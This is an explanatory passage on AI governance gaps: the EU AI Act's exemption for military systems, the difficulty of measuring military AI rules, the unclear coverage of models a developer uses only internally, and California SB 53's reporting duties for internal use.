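The EU AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to an airport operator, the Act still applies to the civilian version, but not to a version made only for the army, even if that version is more dangerous. International humanitarian law still governs how armies fight, but it does not require developers to report incidents to the AI Office.

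Outsiders cannot measure how much governance of military AI exists. Schwab and colleagues left it out because many of the rules are secret, and a missing document could mean either that there is no rule or that the rule is unpublished. Their count of a single prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction may therefore be too low. An analyst should mark military systems as unknown rather than zero, since a zero would imply that somebody had looked and found nothing.

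### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model for months without selling it, for instance to write software or help build the next model. Laws that apply when a product reaches the market may not cover this stage. The models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were still experimental, which shows why this stage matters.

The AI Act is unclear on this point. One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation) exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports the Commission's view that the duties begin with training, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

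Suppose an American company finishes training a model in January and uses it only in its California offices. In October it releases a smaller model in the EU. If the Act applies only once a model reaches the market, the AI Office can supervise only the smaller model, and only from October. Under the Commission's broader reading, the company may have had duties for the larger model all along, but the Office would still need to establish why EU law applies to a model that nobody in Europe has used.

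California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must cover it, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, but the state relies on the developer's own assessments, and the law does not let the office stop the developer from using a model.
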